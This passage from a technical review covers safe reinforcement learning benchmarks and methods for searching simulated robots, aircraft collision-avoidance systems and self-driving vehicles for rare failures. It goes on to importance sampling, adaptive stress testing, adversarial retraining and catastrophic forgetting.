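The right-hand column exaggerates some differences and hides others. On the easiest Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe with a final cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS counts as unsafe with 25.1, as does PPO-Sauté with 94. PPO ignores cost, but its two wins came on tasks where it stayed within the budget anyway, so they don't show that ignoring cost is safe in general.

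No method was best throughout, and the final scores did not reflect large differences during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of the methods exceeded the budget at level 1, averaged over all of training. P3O, which had the most wins, also had the largest excess on all but one of the tasks where any of the four went over budget. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to run under a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. All four methods were within budget on that task by the end of training, but only FOCOPS never exceeded it. PPO-PID had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over budget, as expected from Stooke and colleagues' work on damping the penalty.

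Even this measure leaves out most of the exposure because it ignores costs within the budget. An agent that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every 1,000-step episode has an excess of zero, but its total cost over 500 million steps is 12.5 million.

The long runs also show that an experiment with few seeds can easily mislead. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds at level 1 and calculated the margin of error for smaller numbers of seeds. With three seeds, as in the original Safety Gym experiments, the 95% margin was about 40% of the average score. With five it was 22%, and adding more seeds reduced it only slightly. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the result looked more certain than it did with all 20. The averages over 18 Safety Gym environments are steadier than single-task results, but a small difference between methods on any single task would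 be weak evidence that one is better.

Results also depend on tuning. On the Push task, lowering PPO's limit on the size of each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from about 25 to 81. At the original limit, FOCOPS was ahead with about 50, so changing a setting unrelated to safety reversed the order.

Tomilin and colleagues made the Goal and Push tasks harder in CRAX than in Safety-Gymnasium, so scores on them are not comparable between the two benchmarks. They closely matched another task, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. Trained with PPO-Lagrangian for 2 million steps under the same budget, the robot earned a reward of about 3,000 in both benchmarks, and its cost hovered around 25.

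### Do agents with a world model need fewer failures?

An agent can learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and use it to reject dangerous actions before trying them. CRAX's comparison did not include such methods. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined a world model with a Lagrangian penalty and tested it on five camera-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. After 2 million steps, one version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less cost, the benchmark's measure of unsafe behavior.

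Latyshev and colleagues' method, SPOWL, uses its world model to plan three steps ahead. It also learns an ordinary safe policy. The agent follows the plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its predicted cost is no higher. They tested SPOWL against several other methods on the same tasks, with 5 million steps each and sensor readings instead of images.

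The following results are for the Goal task with the Point robot at level 1. The three constrained methods have a target cost close to zero. TD-MPC2, a world-model method without constraints, is included for reference. The last column is the reported cost rate multiplied by 5 million steps.

| Method | Final return | Final cost per episode | Total cost during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
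| SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 111,000 |

SPOWL earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained method, and its final policy was far safer. It also made progress with the Doggo robot. On Doggo's level 1 Goal task, its return was 19.0, about two-thirds of the unconstrained return, with a final cost of 0.3. SafeDreamer earned 1.1 on the same task, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing.

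The improvement during training was much smaller. In the Point task, SPOWL's final policy had a cost of 1.5 per 1,000 steps, but the average over all of training was 13.3, nearly nine times as high. With Doggo, SPOWL's total training cost was about 143,000. Latyshev and colleagues name violations early in training as their method's most notable limitation. They note that an agent with a world model still needs prior knowledge, because learning an accurate model requires encounters with potentially unsafe states.

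In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot explored a C-shaped maze. Its learned cost model recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states after 30,000 steps of warm-up, and took about 500,000 training steps to become competent. A world model reduces the number of failures an agent needs by letting it reuse what it learned from each one, but the agent still needs the first examples.

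### What the benchmarks leave out

Every failure in these benchmarks happens in a simulator, so nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt. Ji and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over well to complex real-world applications and propose tests on physical robots as future work.

The simulator also detects exactly when a robot touches a vase and immediately reports it to the agent as a cost. In Safety Gym, the robot's distance sensors work separately for each type of object, so the robot never has to tell a vase from a pillar. In a warehouse, somebody would have to build sensors that register each violation, and a learner could repeat a harmful action indefinitely if those sensors missed it. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the sensor readings with small camera images, on five of their eight tasks no method learned a useful policy, not even PPO without constraints.

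Most of the hazards are mild, too. A robot can drive through a danger zone and continue its task at a cost of 1 per step. Algorithms can therefore learn from thousands of violations, which would be impossible if the first were fatal. An average budget of 25 may be reasonable for brief entries into a restricted area, but not for collisions with people.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are inspired by safety problems in robotics but do not simulate them exactly. They argue that researchers need common tasks to identify promising methods, and they designed Safety Gym so that others can add new hazards and layouts. Tomilin and colleagues make a similar argument for speed, since only a fast simulator allows enough repetitions to distinguish real improvements from luck. These arguments justify using a simulator to reject weak methods, but they do not justify trusting a method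 with people because it scored well there.

Engineers who train a policy only in a simulator, as in the isolated-copy strategy, care about its final return and cost. The cost rate matters little to them because failures in the simulator harm nobody. For exploration in the real world, the total cost during training comes first. P3O might therefore be a better choice for training in an isolated copy than for a robot that learns among people. *SafeDojo* (2026) follows the isolated-copy strategy. It improves a robot's policy under a Lagrangian cost limit entirely inside a learned video-prediction model, so the robot does not have to make the dangerous attempts itself.

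Training without a cost limit first and adding one later is less dependable. Tomilin and colleagues tried this at the hardest level, using ordinary PPO for the first half of training and a constrained method for the second. Results improved for a two-legged robot stepping around danger zones but not for the Point robot's Goal task. With a robot arm reaching for targets, three of the four constrained methods ended above the cost limit, so the second half of training had not removed the unsafe behavior learned in the first.

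## How is an isolated copy searched for failures?

The agents in the benchmarks broke their limits thousands of times, so their failures were easy to count. A policy that is ready for a real warehouse should fail so rarely that an ordinary test finds no failures. Engineers therefore search an isolated copy for the failures that remain.

### Why random testing is too slow

The simplest test runs the copy under realistic conditions drawn at random and counts the failures. Suppose it completes n runs without one. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

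(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 faultless trips, the warehouse operator can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, but not a rate of 1 in 2,000. Ruling out one failure in a million trips takes three million faultless trips. At 40 seconds each, that is almost four years of non-stop driving.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars do cause deaths at the human rate, measuring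 that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A new version of the software may have a different failure rate, so miles driven with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

A simulator makes each run easier but does not reduce the number of runs needed to find a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using just under 300,000 episodes. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing for as many episodes as training would have had about a 7% chance of finding no falls, and it took 77 hours on average to find the first one.

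Random testing is also wasteful in a different way for each of the results that engineers may want from a test:

| Result | Warehouse example | What it is for | What the search must cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A failure example | The robot hits a picker who steps backwards out of a gap | Finding and repairing a fault | One dangerous situation |
| A failure rate | One collision per 10,000 trips | Deciding whether to deploy, or which version | Every situation that adds much to the risk |
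| A map of failure types | Most collisions follow late braking, the rest a blocked sensor | Deciding what to repair first | Every type of failure |

### Learning where to look from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind sped up the search with a failure predictor, a neural network f(x) that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from start condition x. In their driving simulator, x was the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. For the humanoid, x was the initial standing pose.

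A predictor needs examples of failure, and the finished humanoid would have supplied only about three in 300,000 episodes. But the same agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, and the records of those falls already existed. The method uses them as follows:

1. For each training episode, record the start condition, whether the agent failed, how far its training had progressed and how much random noise exploration added to its actions. Discard the earliest episodes, when it failed very often.
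2. Train the predictor on these records.
3. Draw a large batch of realistic start conditions at random, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, and compute the predicted risk of each.
4. Run the finished agent from the condition with the highest predicted risk. If it does not fail, go back to step 3.

This saves time because computing a prediction is much faster than simulating an episode. Drawing a new batch each time also stops the search from repeatedly testing one condition that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous.

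The table shows the median cost of finding one failure, over five trained agents for each task.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Drawing ten times as many conditions per batch roughly halved the number of episodes again.

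Uesato and colleagues also tried a method that needs no predictor. It reruns the finished agent from every start condition that caused a failure in training, most recent first. For the humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all its old failures and still fell from other poses, which this method could not find. The predictor can generalise from old failures to similar poses that the agent has never met.

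### Recovering the real failure rate

The driving agent failed about once every five episodes in the guided search, but only because the search picked the most dangerous tracks. To get a realistic failure rate from a test that favours danger, engineers use importance sampling. They test under a distribution Q that contains more dangerous conditions than the real distribution P, and then give each failure a weight to correct for this:

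estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Here N is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a picker steps in front of the warehouse robot on 1% of trips, and the robot hits the picker on 1% of those trips and never has a collision otherwise. The true collision rate is then 1 in 10,000, so a random test of 1,000 trips would probably contain no collision. Engineers instead simulate 1,000 trips in which a picker steps out half the time, and they observe five collisions. This raw rate of 5 in 1,000 is 50 times too high because a picker steps out on 50% of simulated trips but only 1% of real ones. To correct for this, engineers give each collision a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The five collisions then count as 0.1 per 1,000 trips, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

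The test should not favour danger too strongly, because many mildly risky situations can add up to a large share of all failures. Uesato and colleagues worked out the best compromise. For a given number of runs, the random error of the estimate depends on the average of (wc)² over the test, which equals

Σ P(x)²f(x)/Q(x),

if f(x) is the true probability of failure. Among all distributions Q, this sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). In practice, the algorithm draws a condition from P, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again. A condition with a predicted risk of 1% has a 10% chance of staying in the test, and one with a risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. The more dangerous condition is a hundred times as risky but only ten times as likely to stay.

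With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes to estimate the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. Even with importance sampling, estimating a failure rate takes many more episodes than finding one failure. Finding a single fall took 33 episodes.

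Estimated failure rates can also help in choosing which version of an agent to deploy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in its training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so the test could not distinguish between them. The predictor-guided test quickly eliminated the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable. The last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

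### When weaker versions fail differently

The method assumes that the earlier, weaker versions failed in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. Suppose the warehouse robot hit shelves early in training because it cornered too fast. It later learned to corner well, but it also began to squeeze past pickers, which it had never done before. A predictor trained on the early crashes would keep sending the robot around tight corners, where it no longer fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the early and late failures have nothing in common.

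A poor predictor mostly wastes time when the goal is to find a failure example, but it can make an estimated failure rate much too low. Suppose that the robot also crashes on 1 in 10,000 ordinary trips because of an unknown sensor fault, so the true rate is now about 1 in 5,000. The engineers' test contains only 500 ordinary trips, so about 19 times out of 20 it includes no such crash and they still calculate a rate of 1 in 10,000. When a test does contain one, the crash gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and pushes the estimate up to about 1 in 480, ten times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but most engineers run the test once and will probably conclude that the robot is twice as safe as it is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this problem under-coverage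 and warns that the huge weights can make the estimate collapse.

Uesato and colleagues offer several safeguards. Because the predictor learns from weaker agents, it tends to overestimate risk. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its records. Engineers can also run a random test alongside the guided one and use the random test's result if it finds several failures. Running both takes at most twice as long as random testing alone. This doesn't solve the coverage problem for very rare failures, because the random test will find none and the engineers will have to rely on the guided estimate.

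The best evidence that the predictor had not missed much was that the guided estimates agreed with the true failure rate, which the researchers measured with up to 20 million random episodes. An engineer who needs importance sampling because random testing would take too many episodes can't make this comparison. The researchers argue that any guided search is still a large improvement if random testing has little chance of revealing a failure. This is a convincing reason to use guided search to find faults, but a less convincing reason to trust a low estimated failure rate, since such an estimate could lead an operator to deploy an unsafe robot.

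### A searcher that causes the trouble

Uesato and colleagues' search chooses only how a run begins, but many accidents depend on what other people do later. In adaptive stress testing (AST), the searcher is an RL agent that controls the disturbances at every step. A disturbance is anything random that affects the system, such as a gust of wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The system under test stays fixed while the searcher learns to make it fail.

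A searcher with complete freedom could nearly always succeed in an uninteresting way. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can swerve into one's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. They therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. The searcher's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is more negative for less likely disturbances.
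- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, for example how far apart two vehicles were at their closest. This lets it learn from near misses before it has caused any failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward is higher for likelier paths. Suppose one collision in the warehouse requires a single event with a probability of 0.001, while another requires three events with a probability of 0.05 each, for a combined probability of 0.000125. The logarithms sum to −6.9 for the first collision and −9.0 for the second. The searcher gets the same bonus for both collisions, so it learns to choose the likelier one.

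Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system then under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system issues instructions to climb, descend or hold course, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Because the software was compiled and its internal state was hidden, the searcher chose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. These seeds determined how the pilots flew when not following an instruction. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so developers can examine each failure in detail.

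In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. AST found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, random testing found none. In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot needed to respond to an instruction, and that pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. In three-aircraft encounters, AST found 25 near collisions in 100 attempts. Some occurred because the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages and all three were then told to fly at the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

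Many of the other failures were too improbable to justify changing the system, such as those in which a pilot first manoeuvred hard against the instruction. Making the system intervene earlier in such cases would have given pilots more unnecessary alerts.

The searcher was trying to cause collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In nearly six million encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later prototype had an estimated near-collision probability of about 0.017% per encounter. AST can still be used to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the searcher for failures in only one of them. Using 2,700 starting situations to search for each system's failures, it found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The result fits other evidence that ACAS X is safer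 overall, but it also includes situations in which TCAS does better.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and replaced the original tree-search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computation. According to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers have since applied the method to flight management systems.

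### Sorting failures into types

A long list of collisions is hard to use if most of them are variations on one fault. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, using a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Earlier tests of failure-search methods had mostly used simple academic driving programs. In the simulated scenario, a car merges into the truck's lane while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. For a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the noise had a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and about 0.2 metres sideways.

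Random testing found no collision in 2,000 runs, but by the 3/n rule this only excludes a collision rate above 0.15%. A standard academic driving program crashed in 40% of runs. Warner and colleagues then compared adaptive stress testing (AST) with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model to produce noise sequences and keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together. It then retrains the model on those sequences and repeats the process.

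| Method | Training runs | Collisions in the final test | Computing cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | None | 0 of 2,000 runs | Not applicable |
| AST | 1,000 | 94.6% of 300 runs | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 3.1% of 300 runs | $0.52 |

In this table, AST found far more collisions than DiFS, but its collisions tended to follow a single pattern and required very unlikely noise. An RL agent that has found one reliable way to earn its reward gains little by looking for others. The collisions DiFS found were more varied and much more likely to occur. AST is therefore more efficient for checking whether the planner can fail at all, while DiFS is more informative about how it is likely to fail.

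DiFS found nine collisions in its final test. Avoiding four of them would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could, so Warner and colleagues classed only the other five as planner failures.

To sort failures into types, the researchers used principal component analysis, which describes many long sequences as combinations of a few common patterns. Applied to 300 AST collisions, it produced three clusters. Errors in the car's position along the road varied more between collisions and mattered more than sideways errors. The largest pattern values coincided with the moments just before impact, so engineers can see when the planner is most sensitive to noise. When the researchers converted each cluster back into a typical noise sequence and replayed it, the truck crashed again, in both the original scenario and similar ones.

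Such a map contains only failures that the search has found. If AST keeps returning to one pattern, the clusters will be subdivisions of that pattern, and a completely different weakness will be missing. The map was also a rough summary here, since the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road.

### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

The trucking study varied the noise about one nearby car. On a real road, a vehicle interacts with many others over a whole journey, so there are an enormous number of possible sequences, nearly all of them harmless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a way to train adversarial traffic under these conditions.

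In Feng and colleagues' simulator, the surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that an RL agent has learned. Ordinary RL failed at this task because almost none of its data related to crashes. The team kept only the steps at which a crash was about to become possible and joined them together. In one experiment this discarded 99.3% of the data, and the agent then learned to cause crashes.

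For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the tested vehicle crashed about once in 310 runs in the adversarial traffic and once in 6.3 million runs in the normal traffic model. After importance sampling, the two estimates agreed, both overall and for each type of crash. The adversarial traffic needed 91,000 runs to reach the same precision as 190 million runs in the normal model, about 2,100 times fewer.

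The researchers also tested a real car on two closed tracks. The car drove on an empty road, but its software received the positions of virtual vehicles as if they were there. The crash-rate estimate reached the required precision after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With normal virtual traffic, reaching the same precision would have taken more than 20 million runs on either track.

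A test that produces more crashes can still underestimate a vehicle's real crash rate. This happened when Feng and colleagues trained adversarial traffic on data gathered by its own current policy, even though the crash rate rose throughout training. They had to collect the training data with a separate, unchanging policy to get a correct estimate.

Even a correctly weighted crash rate is only as realistic as the traffic model, because the weights convert crashes in adversarial traffic into a rate for the modelled normal traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the modelled ones, importance sampling will reproduce that error in its estimate. Feng and colleagues' tests varied road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers in a common scheme for describing driving scenarios. They left other conditions, including weather, for later work.

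Some of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposal for independent safety tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine two tests that don't require access to the vehicle's software. The Driving Intelligence Test uses adversarial traffic and importance sampling to estimate a crash rate and find unknown failures. The Behavioral Competency Test, like a driving exam, puts the vehicle through predefined situations, such as following another car or reacting to one that cuts in, at several levels of risk.

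They added the exam partly because a study found that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that a search confined to bizarre situations could miss many of the crashes that will happen. It doesn't show that ordinary conditions are more dangerous per mile, since most driving is ordinary. The exam also shows which basic skills are missing, while the traffic test estimates how much the remaining weaknesses matter.

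### What a search without failures proves

The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions from which engineers drew their test runs. If the simulated warehouse floor is always dry, a million faultless trips rule out a failure rate above 3 in a million on dry floors and provide no bound for wet ones. The robot may well handle wet floors too, but engineers would need other evidence to show it.

A guided search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. When AST returned no near collision for an aircraft encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A random test with the same result would have given a bound on the probability of a near collision. Importance sampling has the same problem, because a test with no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero no matter how poorly it covered the dangerous conditions. *Importance Sampling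 for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, and proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples.

Testing every scenario is possible only for small problems. Suppose ten settings describe a warehouse scenario, each with ten possible values. A simulator that runs a million scenarios per second could try all ten billion combinations in under three hours. With twenty settings, it would need about three million years. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in the car industry, practitioners reported that they already used techniques for finding rare events, but named the large number of scenario variables as a key limitation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) says that neither search nor learning methods can guarantee finding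 the most critical scenarios. It also criticises most existing methods for producing scenarios that are either unrealistic or not dangerous enough.

Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but the proof, like a shield's guarantee, holds only for the mathematical model it uses. Lee and colleagues explain that such proofs become impractical for large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only parts of the system.

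A search that finds no failures is more useful if engineers test conditions worse than those they expect. Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the noise of a particular sensor, so a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe in the same scenario. One test therefore covers a range of sensors, but only for the kind of error it includes. In this test, the noise shifts the position of a car that the truck has already detected, so there is no case in which the truck fails to detect the car.

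## How are the lessons transferred, and when do they hold?

Suppose a failure search has found that the warehouse robot hits a picker who steps backwards out of a gap between the shelves just as it rounds the corner. Engineers can transfer this lesson to the real robot in five forms:

| What they transfer | What goes in | What changes in the deployed system | How they check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
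| A retrained policy | Free training in simulators | The whole driving rule | Compare it with the old policy on new simulated scenes, then in supervised trials on the real floor |
| Failure cases added to training | The cases the search found, mixed with ordinary trips | The policy, after another round of training | Test it on new failures of the same and other kinds, and repeat every test the old policy passed |
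| A cost function or failure predictor | Records of simulated failures and successes | The penalty used in later training, or a monitor that triggers a fallback policy | Count missed failures and false alarms on the real robot |
| A list of forbidden situations | The conditions that a group of failures share | A rule that overrides the policy | Replay the failures and confirm that the real sensors recognise the situation |
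| A narrower operating range | Conditions in which failures are rare and the simulator matches measurements | A limit on speed, load or location | Search again inside the limit and confirm that the robot cannot leave it |

Retraining changes the most. A neural network uses the same weights everywhere, so a change that fixes the robot's behavior at the corner can also affect how it drives in the main corridor. The last two forms don't change the policy. Engineers might forbid the robot to round a corner faster than walking pace when its sensors detect a person in a gap, or they might limit it to walking pace in the whole aisle. Such rules are easier to check because they mostly remove options, but a robot that stops more often may block an exit. The rule about gaps slows the robot less than the aisle speed limit does, but it covers only the failure that the search found, and only if the sensors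 detect the person. The speed limit also reduces the harm from failures that nobody has found yet.

### Retraining against an attacker

In closed-loop adversarial training, the search for failures and the retraining alternate, so the policy always trains on its current weaknesses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, tried this in a driving simulator with 500 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic. They used 400 scenes for training and kept 100 for testing. Each training episode has four steps:

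1. Pick a recorded scene and keep its first second.
2. Use a motion-prediction model to propose 32 paths that another car could take in the remaining eight seconds, with a probability for each.
3. Compare each path with the agent's five most recent drives through the scene. The path's score is its own probability multiplied by the estimated chance that it leads to a collision.
4. Run the scene with the highest-scoring path, let the agent drive, and update its policy.

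Suppose the five recent drives are equally likely. A path that has an 8% probability and would hit the agent in four of them scores about 0.064. A path that has a 20% probability but would hit the agent in only one scores 0.04, so the method picks the first path. Once the agent has learned to avoid the car on that path, its recent drives look different and another path scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with training on unchanged recordings, on attacks from hand-written rules, and on attacks computed once before training. The table gives the results on the 100 test scenes.

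| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks computed before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Updating the attacks prevented about a third of the crashes in both kinds of traffic, while attacks computed in advance prevented less than half as many. The hand-written attacks made the agent so cautious that it completed much less of its route.

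The test scenes were new to the agent, but the adversarial traffic came from the same attack method used in its training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) therefore tested agents against several attack methods. Its own method, ADV-0, trains both the agent and the attacker. The attacker learns to generate traffic that lowers the agent's total reward, so it can find failures other than collisions, such as stalling at a junction. The table gives crash rates averaged over six RL algorithms.

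| Traffic in the test | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Attacks from SAGE, a third generator | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Heuristic attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

Compared with training on recordings, ADV-0 lowered the crash rate by 8.5 percentage points against its own attacks and by 7.6 to 9.7 points against the three other kinds of attack. The agents had therefore learned something more general than how to escape one attacker.

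The researchers also searched the recordings for real dangerous moments, such as those less than 0.4 seconds from a collision. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the agent, the near-miss rate in these scenes was 63% after training with ADV-0, 83% with CAT and 90% with recordings alone. These tests also took place in a simulator. Even the best agents crashed in about 16% of ordinary recorded scenes, so the experiments suggest that retraining improves a policy but don't show that it makes one safe enough for the road.

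### Overfitting to the failures that were found

A policy overfits when it learns details of its training cases that don't hold elsewhere. If the simulated picker always steps out of the third gap, the robot may learn to slow down only there. It will then pass every replay of the original failure, so engineers can detect the problem only with cases the policy has not trained on, preferably ones found by a different search method.

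*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which introduced SAGE, found signs of such overfitting. Agents tended to do best against attacks from the generator used to train them. For example, the agent trained with CAT had the lowest collision rate on CAT's attacks. In the ADV-0 experiments, however, agents trained with ADV-0 did better on CAT's attacks than agents trained with CAT did.

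Some failures that a search finds are poor training material because no driver could have avoided them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trained driving policies on attacks that a good driver could survive. A policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 18.7% of normal scenes and 40.3% of adversarial ones. Training on avoidable attacks reduced the rate in normal scenes to 14.8%. The lowest rates, 11.8% in normal scenes and 31.4% in adversarial ones, came from also choosing cases based on the policy's predicted chance of success at its current stage of training.

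Training on too many adversarial scenes can also harm ordinary driving. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrained three driving models on mixtures with 0% to 100% adversarial scenes. In one test, the models only had to plan a path for the next three seconds. On adversarial scenes, all three models planned paths with the fewest collisions after training on 100% adversarial data, which reduced collisions by 9% to 12% compared with 0%. In a second test, the models had to drive, so each decision affected the situations that followed. They did best with 25% or 50% adversarial data. UniAD's driving score, for example, rose from 0.331 to 0.413 with 25%. The second test had only ten scenarios, so it can't establish the ideal share. But engineers who looked only at the adversarial results from the first test would have chosen 100% for every model.

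### When a new fix undoes an old one

Suppose the robot has learned to watch for pickers who step backwards, and engineers then train it on collisions with trolleys. The second round of training adjusts the same weights and can erase the first lesson, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four simulated car-parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Agents that used PPO, which learns only from its latest batch of experience, showed signs of forgetting earlier tasks after each switch. Agents that used SAC, which stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it, retained their skills as long as the buffer held enough samples from the earlier tasks, but forgot them as new samples displaced the old ones.

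More training on the same material can also make a model worse. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model did best after two rounds of RL in a simulator. Further rounds reduced its success rate from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the researchers attribute to forgetting.

One remedy is to freeze the original network and train small added modules, called adapters. With a method of this kind, *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reduced forgetting by 41% compared with RL training of the whole network. But adapters alone are not always enough. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), Li, Mao and colleagues updated two driving planners with seven groups of recorded human driving, one group after another. In their main run, one planner passed 48 of 56 test scenes before the updates. After training with adapters alone, it failed 28 of those 48. When the researchers also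 replayed 512 stored samples from each earlier group, it failed only one. Replay began with the second group, so it didn't protect the planner when the most damaging group came first.

An average score can hide such losses. If a robot passes 90 of 100 scenes before an update and 92 afterwards, it may have learned to handle seven more scenes but now fail five that it used to pass. Li and colleagues therefore compare each updated planner with the deployed one, scene by scene. For their second planner, they counted 146 changes from pass to fail and 56 from fail to pass over 12 series of updates, so the updates undid 38% of the original passes. They trained on new recordings rather than failures found by a search, but a retrained warehouse robot needs the same check.

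The choice of test also matters here. Six of the 12 final versions of that planner looked better than the deployed one when measured by the distance between planned and recorded paths, but all 12 drove worse in simulation. Chance also affects scene-by-scene comparisons. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes, so one or two newly failed scenes would be weak evidence that an update had caused harm.

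### Moving a failure predictor to a real robot

Engineers can avoid the risk of forgetting by leaving the policy unchanged and transferring a prediction of when it will fail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, did this with a robot arm that fits a wrench onto a nut only one or two millimetres narrower than the wrench's opening. They trained the policy in simulation and recorded 10,000 simulated attempts. They then used these records to train a small neural network to estimate the probability that the current attempt will succeed. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again.

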